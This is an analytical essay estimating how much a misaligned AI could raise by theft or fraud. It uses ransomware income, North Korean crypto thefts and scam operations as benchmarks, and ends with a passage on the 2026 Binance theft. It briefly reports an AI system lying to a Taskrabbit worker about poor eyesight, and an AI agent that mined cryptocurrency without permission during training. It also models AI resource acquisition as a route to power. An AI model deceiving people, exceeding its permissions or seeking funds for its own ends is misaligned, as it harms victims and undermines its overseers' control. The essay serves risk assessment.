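# How much could an AI steal? Criminal revenue as a yardstick for AI theft and fraud

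## What the estimate is for, and what a ceiling could mean

Writers on AI risk often suppose that a dangerous AI system would seek money and could get it by crime. People already steal on a large scale over the internet, and estimates of their takings partly answer how much such a system could get. The question matters most for misaligned systems, which pursue goals their developers and users never intended. An illicit AI operation is a misaligned system, or many copies of one, that raises money by theft or fraud for its own ends. A criminal who uses a chatbot to write better scam messages doesn't count, because the money goes to a person.

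Money would matter to such a system mainly because an AI is software that runs on machines somebody has to pay for. With its own funds it could rent more of them and run faster or in more copies. In one imagined scenario in *GPT-2030 and Catastrophic Drives*, a model with an overriding drive to acquire information works out that more computing power would let it do so faster. An AI with money could also hire people. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, published by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, opens with a test in early 2023 in which an AI system paid a worker on the odd-jobs site Taskrabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep bots out. When he asked whether he was working for a robot, it claimed to have poor eyesight. Money can also buy influence, through lobbying or direct payments.

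Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) describes a small real case in which an AI agent tried to mine cryptocurrency without instruction or permission while a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba was training it. Mining means using computing power to earn new coins. The attempt was very different from robbing an exchange, and it isn't evidence of how much an AI could raise.

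### Three crimes with a track record

Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment for releasing them, often while also threatening to publish stolen data. Victims can choose not to pay, so the criminals' income depends on the payment rate, which is the share of victims who pay.

In state-backed cryptocurrency theft, hackers who work for a government, mainly North Korea's, steal digital money. They move the coins themselves, without needing a victim to agree to anything.

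Organised fraud is deception run as a business. Victims send the money themselves because they believe a fake investment, romance or official is real. Much of it comes from scam centres, where staff, many of them trafficked, work in shifts to deceive strangers online.

All of this involves cryptocurrency, which is digital money without a central bank. A network of computers keeps a public ledger of transfers that identifies holders by strings of characters instead of names. Banks have to check who their customers are, but the ledger has no such check, which is why Axios calls cryptocurrency a pathway into the economy for AI agents. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency* (2025) also discusses smart contracts, programs on the ledger that pay out automatically on delivery, so buyer and seller need not trust each other.

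An exchange is a business where customers swap cryptocurrencies for one another or for ordinary money. It usually holds its customers' balances, which form a pool, meaning the wealth that a given kind of crime can reach. For fraud, the pool is the savings of people who answer scammers. A stablecoin is a token that keeps a fixed price against a currency, usually the dollar. The company that issues it can usually block a holder's tokens, which is called freezing whether or not the victim gets the money back. Tether and Circle, two such issuers, froze tokens after thieves hit the exchange Binance in October 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Binance freezes assets after $6.3 bil. heist, crypto industry's biggest* (2026).

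Money laundering means disguising where criminal money came from, and people who do it for others charge a fee. Cash-out is the narrower task of turning stolen assets into money or goods the thief can use. An AI renting computers with stolen assets would need to cash out just as a human thief would, unless the seller accepts stolen cryptocurrency directly.

### What the figures count

Suppose a gang extorts $10 million from a manufacturer. Police and exchanges freeze $3 million of it, and launderers keep $2 million. The manufacturer spends $25 million on repairs and loses $40 million in sales while its factories are shut, and its competitors spend $5 million on security in response. The gross take, the value that leaves the victim and reaches the criminals' accounts or wallets, is $10 million. Kept revenue, the part the gang can spend, is $5 million. Damage, everything the crime costs society,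 is $80 million, or $77 million if the victim recovers the frozen part. Accurate reports of this crime could therefore give figures from $5 million to $80 million, depending on which of the three they measure.

Published figures often mix these up, and most of the large ones measure damage. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report for the research institute GovAI, offers a useful way to sort the costs. Its "direct" costs are money that moves from victim to criminal, roughly the gross take, and only this money could cover an AI's expenses. Response costs cover investigation and repair, defence costs cover prevention, and indirect costs include lost business and lost trust.

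Harm can far exceed criminal revenue. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses rough model inputs of about $165,000 in ransom and $800,000 in harm per successful attack, or nearly five dollars of harm for each dollar of ransom. For other crimes, the ratio is meaningless. A data breach cost the credit firm Equifax about $1.8 billion, none of which went to the intruders. *Who Pays?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts $221.5 million in short-term costs, at least $575 million in legal settlements and at least $1 billion in court-ordered security work.

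Size also depends on whether the income is that of an enterprise, meaning one organisation under common direction, or a market, meaning all the criminals in one line of crime. In the same model of AI misuse, a ten-person ransomware group launches 200 attacks a year, succeeds in 6.4% of them and collects about $2.1 million. That is $210,000 per person before costs, which in the model counts as plausible but unexceptional pay for someone with those skills in the West. On the same assumptions, the whole market takes about $600 million, nearly 300 times as much as the group.

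The boundary between an enterprise and a market is blurry in practice. UNICRI's *Tracking the unseen* (2026), from the United Nations' crime research institute, describes how, over more than a decade, skilled criminals went from carrying out attacks themselves to selling tools and services, including ransom negotiation, to less skilled criminals. A ransomware payment may therefore be split among several enterprises. An illicit AI operation doesn't fit neatly into either category. If its copies act under common direction, it counts as one enterprise, but with enough copies it might have as many workers as a whole market, and the $2.1 million comparison would then make little sense.

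Criminal revenue also differs in timing. Ransomware and fraud bring in many payments spread over a year, while a theft from an exchange brings in everything at once. Martin (2026) reported in *Binance hit by record $6.3 billion crypto hack, scrambles to freeze funds* that the Binance coins left in about 20 minutes. An enterprise that steals $1 billion once in five years averages $200 million a year but takes in nothing in most years. Which of those numbers matters depends on how the money would be used. Renting computers month after month requires steady income, while one large purchase could be made with the proceeds of a single theft.

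### Ceiling, floor or starting point

The record is the most that any comparable criminal enterprise has earned. An AI's income is some multiple, m, of the record, and the whole disagreement is about how large m is.

People who read the record as a ceiling think m is at most about 1. Their best argument is that the rewards of online crime have tempted very large numbers of people for decades, including a government with its own hacking teams, so someone would probably have taken ten times as much already if that only required more skill. Skill may also not be what limits income. *Beyond the Hype*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, argues that innovation in business models has driven cybercrime more than technical capability has, and that criminals innovate when they must, not necessarily when a new technology arrives. If victims' refusal to pay or the difficulty of cashing out holds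 income down, a better hacker would face the same obstacle. But the lack of bigger thefts so far shows only that humans have run out of easy gains. Humans are limited by the need for sleep, disputes with accomplices and fear of prison, which may not limit an AI.

The floor reading puts m at 1 or more, because an AI at least as able as people in every relevant skill could do whatever they have done, and could do it in many copies at once. Matt Levine, a Bloomberg columnist, jokes in *AI Can Steal Crypto Now* (2025) that if you asked a superintelligent machine how to make money, the answer you would hope for is to steal everyone's crypto. But the record-holders had more than skill. North Korea's hackers work for a state that will not hand them over, and scam centres have buildings and captive staff. An AI would have to buy or replace those things. The record is also the best result out of a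 great many attempts, so expecting a newcomer to match it is like expecting a competent new novelist to sell as many copies as the best-selling one. A floor based on the typical enterprise would be much lower and much easier to defend.

Reading the record as a starting point means leaving m open and working it out. Lukosiute and colleagues do something similar for damage, multiplying a baseline by the uplift, which is the increase that AI causes compared with the same criminals without it. A 20% uplift on roughly $500 billion a year, for example, adds $100 billion. They leave estimating the uplift to future work. Their question is about human criminals with AI tools, whereas for an illicit AI operation the calculation should use the revenue it keeps. The method still applies, and anyone who uses it to claim a large m has to name the limit that moved. An AI that reached twice as many victims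 but kept half as large a share of the take would have the same amount to spend. Of the three readings, this seems to be the only one that can accommodate new evidence. A ceiling or a floor is then a possible result of the calculation that someone would have to demonstrate.

### A record is a weak bound

The largest theft so far is not a limit on how much can be stolen, though people who read the estimate as a ceiling often treat it as one. An 80,000 Hours article on how AI could cause a catastrophe gives the largest cryptocurrency hack, as of March 2022, as the $624 million stolen from the Ronin Network. In February 2025, North Korean hackers stole $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, according to CSIS. The Binance theft came to about $6.36 billion, roughly ten times the Ronin theft and less than five years after it, according to *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance* (2026)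 by TRM Labs, a firm that traces stolen coins.

If past and future thefts are independent draws from the same distribution, the chance that the next theft is larger than all n before it is 1/(n+1). After 99 thefts, that chance is one in a hundred, but the chance that at least one of the following 99 sets a new record is one half. When theft sizes are very unequal, a new record can also be far larger than the old one. If the largest thefts follow a power law with exponent a, a theft that breaks the record is at least k times as large as the old record with probability k^(−a). If a were 1, for example, half of all new records would be at least double the old one. These calculations assume that the distribution stays the same, but exchanges grow and thieves learn.

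An upper bound has to come from a mechanism that limits theft. For example, nobody can take more from an exchange than it holds, and that limit applies even if there have been few thefts. Long plateaus in a market's yearly total also deserve more weight than the size of the biggest haul, because a total made up of many separate payments varies less by chance.

### Who makes the comparison

Holden Karnofsky's essay on the blog Cold Takes, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, is one of the better-known arguments that money would give AI systems power. Karnofsky assumes an AI about as capable as a person working remotely, not a superintelligence, that takes 10^30 calculations to train and 10^14 a second to run. The calculations used in training would be enough to run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, so the computers that trained the system could run several hundred million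 copies for a year. Those copies could earn money, rent hardware and run more copies.

Crime is a minor theme in Karnofsky's essay, which gives no figure for what theft might bring in. The AIs Karnofsky imagines earn money mostly from trading and research, and use hacking to get access to servers. In the scenario Karnofsky thinks most likely, humans build a huge AI population themselves because it is profitable, so the AIs hardly need stolen money. Stolen money would matter more if humans kept advanced AI scarce and a single system had to find its first computers, because even a modest sum could grow.

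The 80,000 Hours article that cites Ronin comes closer to treating criminal revenue as a floor on what AI could steal. It points out that such thefts took only the hacking abilities humans have now, and infers that a much more capable AI could break into almost any system. That inference covers access to systems, but not how much money an AI could then take or keep.

The bluntest version of the argument is in the comments under *We will be around in 30 years*, a post on the forum LessWrong. In the post, the user mukashi doubts that an artificial general intelligence, an AI with broad human-level abilities or better, could kill everyone before people had time to respond. One commenter replied that superintelligence "trivially gets you resources", citing cryptocurrency hacks worth hundreds of millions of dollars and ransomware. Since humans regularly commit these crimes, the commenter reasoned,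 a superintelligence should be "many orders of magnitude better" at making money online. The existing crimes are fair evidence for a minimum that a superintelligence could steal, but they don't show that it could steal many orders of magnitude more, because a thousandfold gain in skill can't bring in a thousand times the money if there isn't that much to steal.

Mukashi did not dispute that a machine could hack crypto, but doubted that it could do so without raising alarms, and saw many steps between having the coins and having a weapon. The record on alarms is mixed. Nobody noticed the Ronin theft for six days, while Binance confirmed its loss on the day it happened. The commenter answered that discovery would not matter once the AI was too powerful or too widely distributed to stop. That may be right about whether the AI survives, but it is doubtful about whether it keeps the money, since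 a stablecoin issuer can freeze stolen tokens without knowing who took them or being able to reach the thief.

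## Ransomware income and why it stopped growing

Ransomware works much like a franchise. Operators write the software, run the website where victims negotiate, and lease both to affiliates, who break into companies and demand the money. *Showing the Receipts* (Cable, Gray and McCoy, 2024) found that affiliates normally get the larger part of each ransom. LockBit, for years one of the biggest brands, offers affiliates 80%, and the payments the paper traced roughly match that. Affiliates can move to another brand for better terms, and their share tends to rise with the size of the ransom.

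Gangs base the ransom on the victim's revenue. Victims who consider paying often hire a negotiator, who haggles and then buys and sends the cryptocurrency.

Ransomware income used to be tiny. In *Ransomware Payments in the Bitcoin Ecosystem*, Paquet-Clouston, Haslhofer and Dupont (2018) traced payments to 35 ransomware families and found a total of at least $12.8 million from 2013 to mid-2017. Individuals and small groups ran much of the trade then and asked for small sums. According to *A Tale of Two Markets* (2022), the franchises, which set each ransom to suit the victim, have dominated since 2019.

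### How the payments are counted

Nearly all known ransoms are paid in Bitcoin, whose public ledger shows payments but doesn't name the holders. To add up the ransoms, researchers have to learn from victims, police or leaked chats which addresses belong to gangs, then trace money from those addresses to find others.

The best-known totals come from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, most recently in *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026). Chainalysis doesn't publish the addresses behind these totals, so outsiders can't reproduce them.

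Cable and colleagues built a public count of ransom payments by starting with negotiators, who have less reason than gangs to hide their transfers. Two groups of wallets, probably run by one negotiator, had sent 41% of the franchise payments in the largest public list. The researchers searched those wallets' other transfers for money that went on to known ransomware addresses, then looked for similar payments nearby. They found $917 million paid to 1,013 addresses, of which only $240 million had been on the public list. When they checked their addresses against a second tracing firm's data, about 94% had passed money to something that firm had marked as illicit, and only eight looked like possible mistakes.

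So false alarms seem rare, and the errors are mostly undercounts, because ransoms paid to unidentified wallets go uncounted. Chainalysis also leaves out Monero, a cryptocurrency designed to be hard to trace. That gap is probably small, since payments reported to the US Treasury between 2022 and 2024 included about $26 million in Monero and $2.0 billion in Bitcoin. However, victims of gangs that insist on Monero may report less.

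### The yearly totals

Chainalysis's totals for past years rise as investigators identify more ransomware wallets, so the table gives both the first published and the later revised figures. The 2023 and 2024 figures come partly from Chainalysis's *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025). The first figure for 2022 is calculated by undoing a 24% upward revision mentioned in ASIS's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023*.

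| Year | First published | Later revision |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | – | $220 million |
| 2020 | $350 million | $905 million |
| 2021 | – | $983 million |
| 2022 | about $457 million | $567 million |
| 2023 | $1.1 billion | $1.25 billion |
| 2024 | $814 million | $892 million |
| 2025 | $820 million | – |

Ransomware income roughly quadrupled between 2019 and 2020 and has had no clear trend since. It averaged about $900 million a year from 2020 through 2025, and was lower in 2025 than in either 2020 or 2021.

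Ransomware income was probably about flat in 2025. The widely quoted 8% fall compares a 2024 figure that had been revised upward over a year with a first estimate for 2025. Comparing the first estimates for both years gives a rise of less than 1%. Chainalysis expects the 2025 total to approach or pass $900 million, which is about what it would reach if it were revised upward as much as the 2024 total was.

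The drop after 2023 is much better supported, because a separate count also shows it. FinCEN's *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025), from the US Treasury's financial-crime unit, adds up the suspicious payments that banks and other financial firms report. The total fell by a third, from $1.1 billion in 2023 to $734 million in 2024, compared with a 29% fall in Chainalysis's revised totals. The bank reports include attempted payments, can count the same money more than once, and leave out unreported ransoms, so the dollar amounts are close partly by luck. Luck is a less likely explanation for two such different methods both showing a drop of about 30%.

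### More attacks for the same money

Gangs claimed about 50% more victims in 2025 than in 2024, the most on record. If income fell 8%, income per claimed attack fell 39%, to 0.92 / 1.5 = 0.61 of its 2024 level. If the 2025 total ends up at $900 million, income per claimed attack fell 33% and total income was about flat. This is about as close as the subject comes to a natural experiment on whether more attacks bring in more money.

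The 50% rise in claimed attacks comes from eCrime.ch, which counts posts on leak sites, the web pages where gangs name their victims to put pressure on them. Gangs post false claims there. After police raided LockBit, up to 68% of its posts were repeats or inventions, according to an analyst quoted in *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report*, and more than 100 organisations appeared on two or more sites in 2024. But false claims would have to be very common to explain the fall in income per attack. If a fifth of the 2025 claims were false and none of the 2024 claims were, income per attack would still have fallen by 23%. At least 39% of the 2025 claims would have to be false to cancel the fall completely, and more if some 2024 claims were false, as some of LockBit's were.

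Chainalysis puts the ransomware payment rate at 28% for 2025, possibly the lowest ever. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives the earlier rates as 78.9% in 2022, 72.2% in 2023 and 63.8% in 2024. That series looks odd because the rate falls by seven or eight points a year and then by 36 points in 2025. The 2024 figure also conflicts with what Chainalysis reported a year earlier, that less than half of the incidents recorded in 2024 led to payment. Kivu, a firm that helps victims respond to attacks, reported that around 30% of negotiations led to payment.

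Whether more or fewer victims paid in 2025 than in 2024 depends on which 2024 payment rate is used. If the rate was 63.8%, the number of paying victims fell by a third and the average payment rose by 40%. If it was 30%, the number of paying victims rose by 40% and the average payment fell by a third. Income per claimed attack fell by the same amount in both cases, so it is the safer number to use.

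Evidence from actual cases supports the low payment rate, though not the sudden drop. Coveware, which negotiates for victims, saw 23% of them pay in the third quarter of 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Ransomware Payments Dropped in Q3 2025*. Veeam, Coveware's parent company, reported a new record low for the second quarter of 2026 in its *Cyber Extortion Review*. The security firm GuidePoint saw under 21% of victims pay in its own negotiations in the third quarter, according to Trent (2026), *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop*.

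Surveys report much higher payment rates. In Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026*, 48% of victims paid, and SC Media's *Ransomware payments fail to prevent repeat attacks, new data shows* (2026) reports 54% worldwide from a study by the security firm Proofpoint. Part of the gap arises because Sophos' 48% covers only victims whose files the attackers managed to lock, which happened in 56% of attacks. That means about 27% of all attacks led to a payment over locked files, close to the other estimates. But Sophos also found that 48% is in line with a four-year average of roughly 50%, so victims with locked files don't seem to have become less willing to pay. Negotiators' clients are a selected group too, since they have hired experts who can tell them what a payment is likely to achieve. A payment rate between a fifth and a third of all attacks seems well supported, but a collapse in that rate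 within one year does not.

### How the median can rise while the total stands still

Over the same year the median payment, the middle one when payments are ranked by size, rose 368%, from $12,738 to $59,556. This increase doesn't show whether the total rose or fell.

Suppose nine victims pay in one year: four pay $1,000 each, one pays $12,000, two pay $60,000 each and two pay $700,000 each. The total is $1,536,000 and the median is $12,000. The next year the four smallest payers refuse, and the two largest bargain their ransoms down to $640,000 each. The median of the five remaining payments rises fivefold to $60,000, although no victim pays more than before, and the total falls 8% to $1,412,000.

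*The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* shows that ransomware payments in 2024 clustered below about $1,000, around $10,000, and above $100,000. Nearly all the money is in the top cluster, while the median depends on how many tiny payments there are. If the people who used to pay a few hundred dollars for their files stop doing so, the median jumps and the gangs' income hardly changes. Chainalysis hasn't shown that this happened, but it is the simplest explanation that fits both the median and the total.

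It also explains why medians from different sources seem to conflict. FinCEN's median for 2024 is $155,257, twelve times Chainalysis's, presumably because few people report a $500 ransom through a bank.

### Would more attacks bring in more money?

Corsin Camichel of eCrime.ch thinks the 2025 figures suggest that "attackers are working harder for diminishing returns". One possible explanation is saturation, meaning that gangs were already attacking the victims likely to pay, so additional attacks hit companies that can't or won't. Another is that victims became less willing to pay for reasons unrelated to the number of attacks, and gangs attacked more of them to make up for it. In that case the extra attacks did earn money, and without them income would have dropped by about a third.

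If the ransomware market is saturated, an illicit AI operation that raised the number of attacks tenfold would add little to today's total income. If income has stalled because victims keep adapting, the same increase could bring in several times today's total, at least until victims adapted again.

Earlier years somewhat favour the treadmill explanation. In FinCEN's data, incidents rose 25% in 2023 and payments rose 77%. In 2024 incidents fell 2% and payments fell 33%, so income can drop sharply without a surge in attacks. The rising median payment also favours the treadmill, because gangs resorting to less lucrative targets should be collecting smaller payments. Three data points are not decisive, but this evidence does make 2025 weak evidence that additional attacks earn nothing, and better evidence that the number of attacks is a poor guide to income.

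### The proposed causes

**Police action** has the best evidence behind it. In December 2023 US authorities disrupted ALPHV, also known as BlackCat, and the group soon shut down in an exit scam, with its operators keeping money they owed their affiliates. In February 2024 an international operation called Cronos seized LockBit's servers and got into its internal systems. Payments to LockBit fell by about 79% in the second half of that year. LockBit kept operating, and in May 2025 someone hacked it and published its database. *Inside LockBit* (Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues, 2025) found 75 user accounts there, of which LockBit's staff had labelled 62 "newbie" and five "verified". Judging by usernames, at least seven affiliates from before the raid had stayed.

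The effect on the whole market is less certain. FinCEN attributes $395 million to ALPHV and $252 million to LockBit from 2022 to 2024, or about $216 million a year between them. The market fell by $366 million in 2024. Losing both gangs completely, with no one replacing them, would explain about 60% of that fall, or more if 2023 was an unusually good year for them. The timing is plausible if a single record payment of $75 million is excluded. Without that payment, income in the first half of 2024 was about 14% lower than a year earlier; with it, income was 2.4% higher.

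The evidence shows that the police ruined LockBit's income, and they probably caused much of the overall fall in 2024. The usual objection is that other gangs replace the ones that are shut down, and a new brand called RansomHub did take in many of the displaced affiliates. But Lizzie Cookson of Coveware told Chainalysis that no group quickly absorbed the two gangs' share, the way others had after earlier takedowns. Police action explains less about 2025, when the authorities turned to the hosting companies and shared tools that gangs rely on, and the number of attacks gangs claimed rose by half.

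Every analyst lists better backups and incident response among the reasons ransomware income stopped growing. Cookson says victims more often find that restoring from backups is faster and cheaper than paying. This explanation is plausible, but it comes mostly from firms that sell recovery services, and the Sophos survey is evidence against it. Attackers locked the data in 56% of attacks, up from 50% the year before, and the payment rate among those victims barely changed.

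Backups don't help when the threat is to publish stolen data, but victims have another reason to refuse because paying has not reliably kept the data private. During Operation Cronos, police found that LockBit had kept data after victims paid to have it deleted. Proofpoint found that 22% of British organisations that paid then faced further extortion. In 2026 a leak of internal chats from the Silent Ransom Group identified several victims who had paid to keep their names out of the news. Coveware reported in *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) that nearly 80% of incidents involving only stolen data ended without a payment.

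The ransomware gang CL0P has run the same kind of campaign five times since 2021. It breaks into one widely used product, then extorts the customers whose data was inside. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that close to 25% of victims paid the first time, which probably earned CL0P tens of millions of dollars after it spent a few hundred thousand. Victims in 2021 often couldn't tell what the gang had taken and saw payment as a way to make the problem go away. The later campaigns also reached many victims, but those victims were less willing to pay. Distrust of promises to delete stolen data looks like the best-supported of the explanations that concern victims, because gangs have broken specific promises. Victims would have the same reason to distrust an AI, since nobody could check whether it had deleted the files either.

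The effect of **legal pressure** is harder to measure. Governments have sanctioned LockBit's administrators and some affiliates, which makes paying them legally risky, and Coveware argues that paying rarely frees a company from its duty to tell regulators and customers. Nobody seems to have counted how many victims refused to pay for this reason. In the Sophos survey, local and state government had the highest share of victims who paid, at 72%, although one would expect official disapproval to matter most in that sector.

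**A shift to smaller victims** would lower income per attack even if victims were no less willing to pay. Camichel sees fewer big intrusions and more volume aimed at small and medium firms, on the theory that they pay faster. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) describes a market split between costly targeted attacks on large companies and cheap mass campaigns against mid-sized ones. The gang Akira ran mass campaigns at record volume in July and August 2025, with lower demands and an above-average payment rate. The shift therefore seems real for at least some gangs, but it may not explain the total, since the median payment rose in the same year. By the second quarter of 2026, large companies were again a growing part of Coveware's cases, at 19%, up from 14%.

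The last explanation is **an oversupply of access and tools**. Some affiliates buy their way into a network from initial access brokers, criminals who break in and sell the entry to others. The average price of such access fell from about $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026, according to data that the firm Darkweb IQ gave Chainalysis. Darkweb IQ attributes the fall to a glut, caused partly by automation and AI-assisted tools. Up to 85 extortion groups are now active. The fall in price is well documented for a black market, but it explains why attacks rose rather than why income didn't. If gangs had been held back by the difficulty of getting into networks, access at a third of the price should have made them richer. Brokers received only about $14 million in 2025, under 2% of what victims paid. Gangs' income appears to be limited instead by how few victims will pay.

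### The figures for 2026

Chainalysis's latest full-year total is for 2025, so the best guide to 2026 is Coveware's caseload, which is small and varies widely from quarter to quarter. The average payment was about $680,000 in the first quarter, $1.88 million in the second and $1.03 million in the third. The median moved in the opposite direction each time, from $300,000 to $150,000 to $400,000. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) attributes the second-quarter spike to a handful of very large payments, many from law firms whose clients' files the Silent Ransom Group had threatened to publish. Some victims whose business depends on confidentiality evidently still pay to keep stolen files private.

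These figures suggest that ransomware income may not stay near its 2025 total of $900 million. In the third quarter of 2025, 23% of Coveware's cases ended in a payment and the average payment was $377,000, so the average case brought in about $87,000. A year later, payment rates were still near their historic lows, but if about a fifth of victims paid, the average case brought in about $205,000, more than twice as much. A few rich victims in a small sample could account for that increase, and Coveware's clients aren't the whole market, so the 2026 total will be better evidence of whether the plateau has ended.

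### What one group earns

The yearly totals cover the whole ransomware market. The best-documented single brand, ALPHV, accounts for about $395 million in FinCEN's data, or $132 million a year over the full three years. But ALPHV closed in January 2024, so if nearly all the money came in before then, the rate was closer to $190 million a year. LockBit averaged $84 million a year and Akira about $40 million.

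An older set of accounts gives a similar figure. The appendix to a study by Cong, Harvey and colleagues includes a monthly balance sheet for one unnamed gang. It adds up to about $139 million for the twelve months from April 2019 to March 2020. That figure covers the gang's "umbrella operations", so it is presumably the amount before affiliates took their share. The last nine months of 2019 come to $107 million, nearly half of Chainalysis's total for the whole market that year. Either this gang was extraordinarily dominant or the 2019 total is still too low. The second seems at least as likely, because the estimates for other early years have been revised upward.

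Strictly speaking, none of these sums went to a single organisation. If ALPHV's operators took a fifth, as LockBit's do, they kept about $38 million of the $190 million a year, and the other $152 million went to affiliates, who could move to another brand at any time. The right comparison for an illicit AI operation depends on how much of the work it does itself. One that handled the software, the break-ins and the ransom negotiations would have no affiliates to pay, so the full $190 million would apply.

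Today's gangs are smaller. In the third quarter of 2026, no group accounted for more than 6% of Coveware's cases. If a group's share of income matches its share of cases, which is a rough assumption, 6% of the 2025 market is about $50 million a year before any split.

The largest known ransomware payment is the $75 million that one victim paid to a gang called Dark Angels in the first half of 2024. It made up about 8% of that year's worldwide ransomware income and was more than half of ALPHV's average annual income.

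## North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts

On 29 October 2026, thieves took $6.36 billion from Binance, about seven times the roughly $900 million that all the world's ransomware gangs together take in a year. The FBI blames North Korea, whose hackers had already stolen more cryptocurrency than any other group that investigators have identified.

The most recent totals are in TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*, published the day after the Binance theft. TRM counts about $12.8 billion stolen in 100 incidents since 2017, including $7.4 billion in 2026. North Korea's share of the value stolen in all crypto hacks rose from 7% in 2020 to 85% in the first ten months of 2026. If $7.4 billion is 85% of the total, all other crypto hackers stole about $1.3 billion in those ten months. Without the Binance theft, North Korea's share for 2026 would be about 44%.

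### Why the totals differ

Chainalysis counts at least $6.75 billion stolen by the end of 2025 (White, 2026, *It's always North Korea*), including $2.02 billion in 2025, a yearly record at the time (Fortune, 2025). That is a quarter more than TRM's $5.4 billion for 2017 to 2025, which is TRM's total minus its figure for 2026.

Most of the gap probably comes from attribution. Analysts have to infer who the thief was, and each firm decides how sure it needs to be. For 2024, TRM Labs' *The Bybit Hack* gives about $800 million, counting only attacks that TRM attributes to North Korea with moderate or higher confidence. Chainalysis counted $1.34 billion in 47 incidents that year, according to The Record. That year accounts for $540 million of the $1.35 billion difference between the two firms. Chainalysis's 47 incidents in one year are nearly half as many as TRM counts in almost ten, so Chainalysis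 evidently attributes many more thefts to North Korea.

The choice of price matters less, at least for a single theft. According to EconoTimes' *TRM Labs Links $6.3 Billion Binance Theft to North Korea-Linked Hackers* (2026), TRM valued the Binance coins at $6.36 billion when they moved and $6.23 billion a day later. The difference is only 2%, but that is $130 million, about what the ransomware brand ALPHV averaged in a year. The coins stolen from Bybit also lost value within days, according to *North Korean hackers pull off the biggest heist of all time* (Morris, 2025). Published figures for Bybit run from $1.4 billion to $1.5 billion. Over a decade, the choice of price could matter far more, because a coin stolen in 2017 may be worth a very different sum today. The price at the time of the theft is the sensible one for the gross take, since that is what the victim lost.

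A monitoring team set up by a group of UN member states estimated that North Korea stole $2.837 billion in cryptocurrency from January 2024 to September 2025, according to The Daily Hodl's *North Korea Steals $2,837,000,000 in Bitcoin and Crypto in 21 Months* (2025). That is $135 million a month, close to the $140 million a month implied by Chainalysis's figures for 2024 and 2025. Much of this agreement comes from the Bybit theft alone, which makes up more than half of the monitoring team's total and nearly half of Chainalysis's.

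An older official estimate is much lower. In December 2022, South Korea's spy agency estimated that North Korea had stolen $1.1 billion over the previous five years, more than half of it in 2022, according to Associated Press' *Blockchain intelligence firms link North Korea to $6.3B hack on Binance* (2026). Subtracting Chainalysis's figures for 2023 through 2025 from its total leaves about $2.7 billion for all earlier years. Either the agency used a stricter standard or investigators have since found many older thefts.

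White thinks the true sum is higher than any of these totals, because they include only thefts that somebody noticed and could attribute to North Korea. The totals could also be too high, since an analyst who expects North Korea to be behind every large theft will sometimes be wrong. A disagreement of 25% hardly matters for a rough estimate of what an AI could steal, but the distribution of the money over time is a much bigger problem.

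### Five thefts and a meaningless average

Five of TRM's 100 incidents accounted for $9.1 billion of the $12.8 billion. The table's figure for the Japanese exchange DMM Bitcoin is the $9.1 billion minus the amounts stolen in the other four.

| Theft | When | Value | Share of the total since 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binance | October 2026 | $6.36 billion | 50% |
| Bybit | February 2025 | $1.46 billion | 11% |
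| Ronin Network | March 2022 | $620 million | 5% |
| Bitget | 2026 | $388 million | 3% |
| DMM Bitcoin | 2024 | about $0.3 billion | 2% |
| The other 95 | 2017 to 2026 | $3.7 billion | 29% |

The other 95 thefts average about $39 million, which is comparable to what the ransomware gang Akira takes in a year. Matching Binance would require 160 thefts of that size.

By TRM's figures, North Korea stole an average of $600 million a year from 2017 to 2025, then twelve times that in the first ten months of 2026. TRM's running total had just passed $6 billion when The Block published *North Korea accounts for 76% of 2026 crypto hack losses* (2026) at the end of April 2026. The Binance theft on 29 October therefore took about as much as North Korea had stolen from 2017 through April 2026. It raised the average since 2017 from roughly $650 million a year to $1.3 billion.

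An average also hides the lean periods. TRM counted 30 North Korean hacks in 2023 up to mid-August, which took about $200 million in total, or less than $7 million each (Fortune, 2023). The year before had been a record for crypto theft, with thieves of all kinds taking nearly $4 billion. Fortune attributed much of the downturn to falling cryptocurrency prices, which makes sense if thefts are counted in dollars, because the same number of coins is then worth less.

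The pattern had changed by 2026, when two North Korean attacks in April, on the crypto-finance platforms KelpDAO and Drift, took $577 million. They made up 3% of the year's hacks worldwide up to then and 76% of the value stolen. That implies about 65 other hacks averaging just under $3 million each, about a hundredth of the average North Korean theft in those months.

TRM Labs' *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026* describes the country's best teams as running a few carefully chosen operations a year, and finds that they have become more selective without attacking more often. Chainalysis counted 47 incidents in 2024, but both can be right if less able teams carried out most of them. Either way, the number of attacks is a poor guide to income here, as it was for ransomware, though for a different reason. North Korea's income depends on whether one of a handful of attempts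 reaches a very large balance.

### The Binance theft

Binance is the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Like other exchanges, it keeps some of its customers' coins in hot wallets, which are connected to the internet so that it can pay withdrawals quickly, and the rest offline in cold wallets. Unauthorised withdrawals from the hot wallets began at about 4:05 p.m. New York time on 29 October. TRM followed the coins across ten blockchains, the separate ledgers on which different cryptocurrencies run. Most of the coins left within about 20 minutes, so the rate was up to $300 million a minute.

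Binance put the loss at about $6.3 billion and suspended withdrawals. It said it would cover customers' losses in full and had already set aside more than $6.34 billion, including $5 billion in the same kinds of coin the thieves took. Stablecoin issuers and others froze roughly $3 billion, so the thieves can spend much less than they took. Binance's investigators first looked at a compromised laptop, then considered other ways the thieves could have got in. A day after the theft, they had not settled on a cause.

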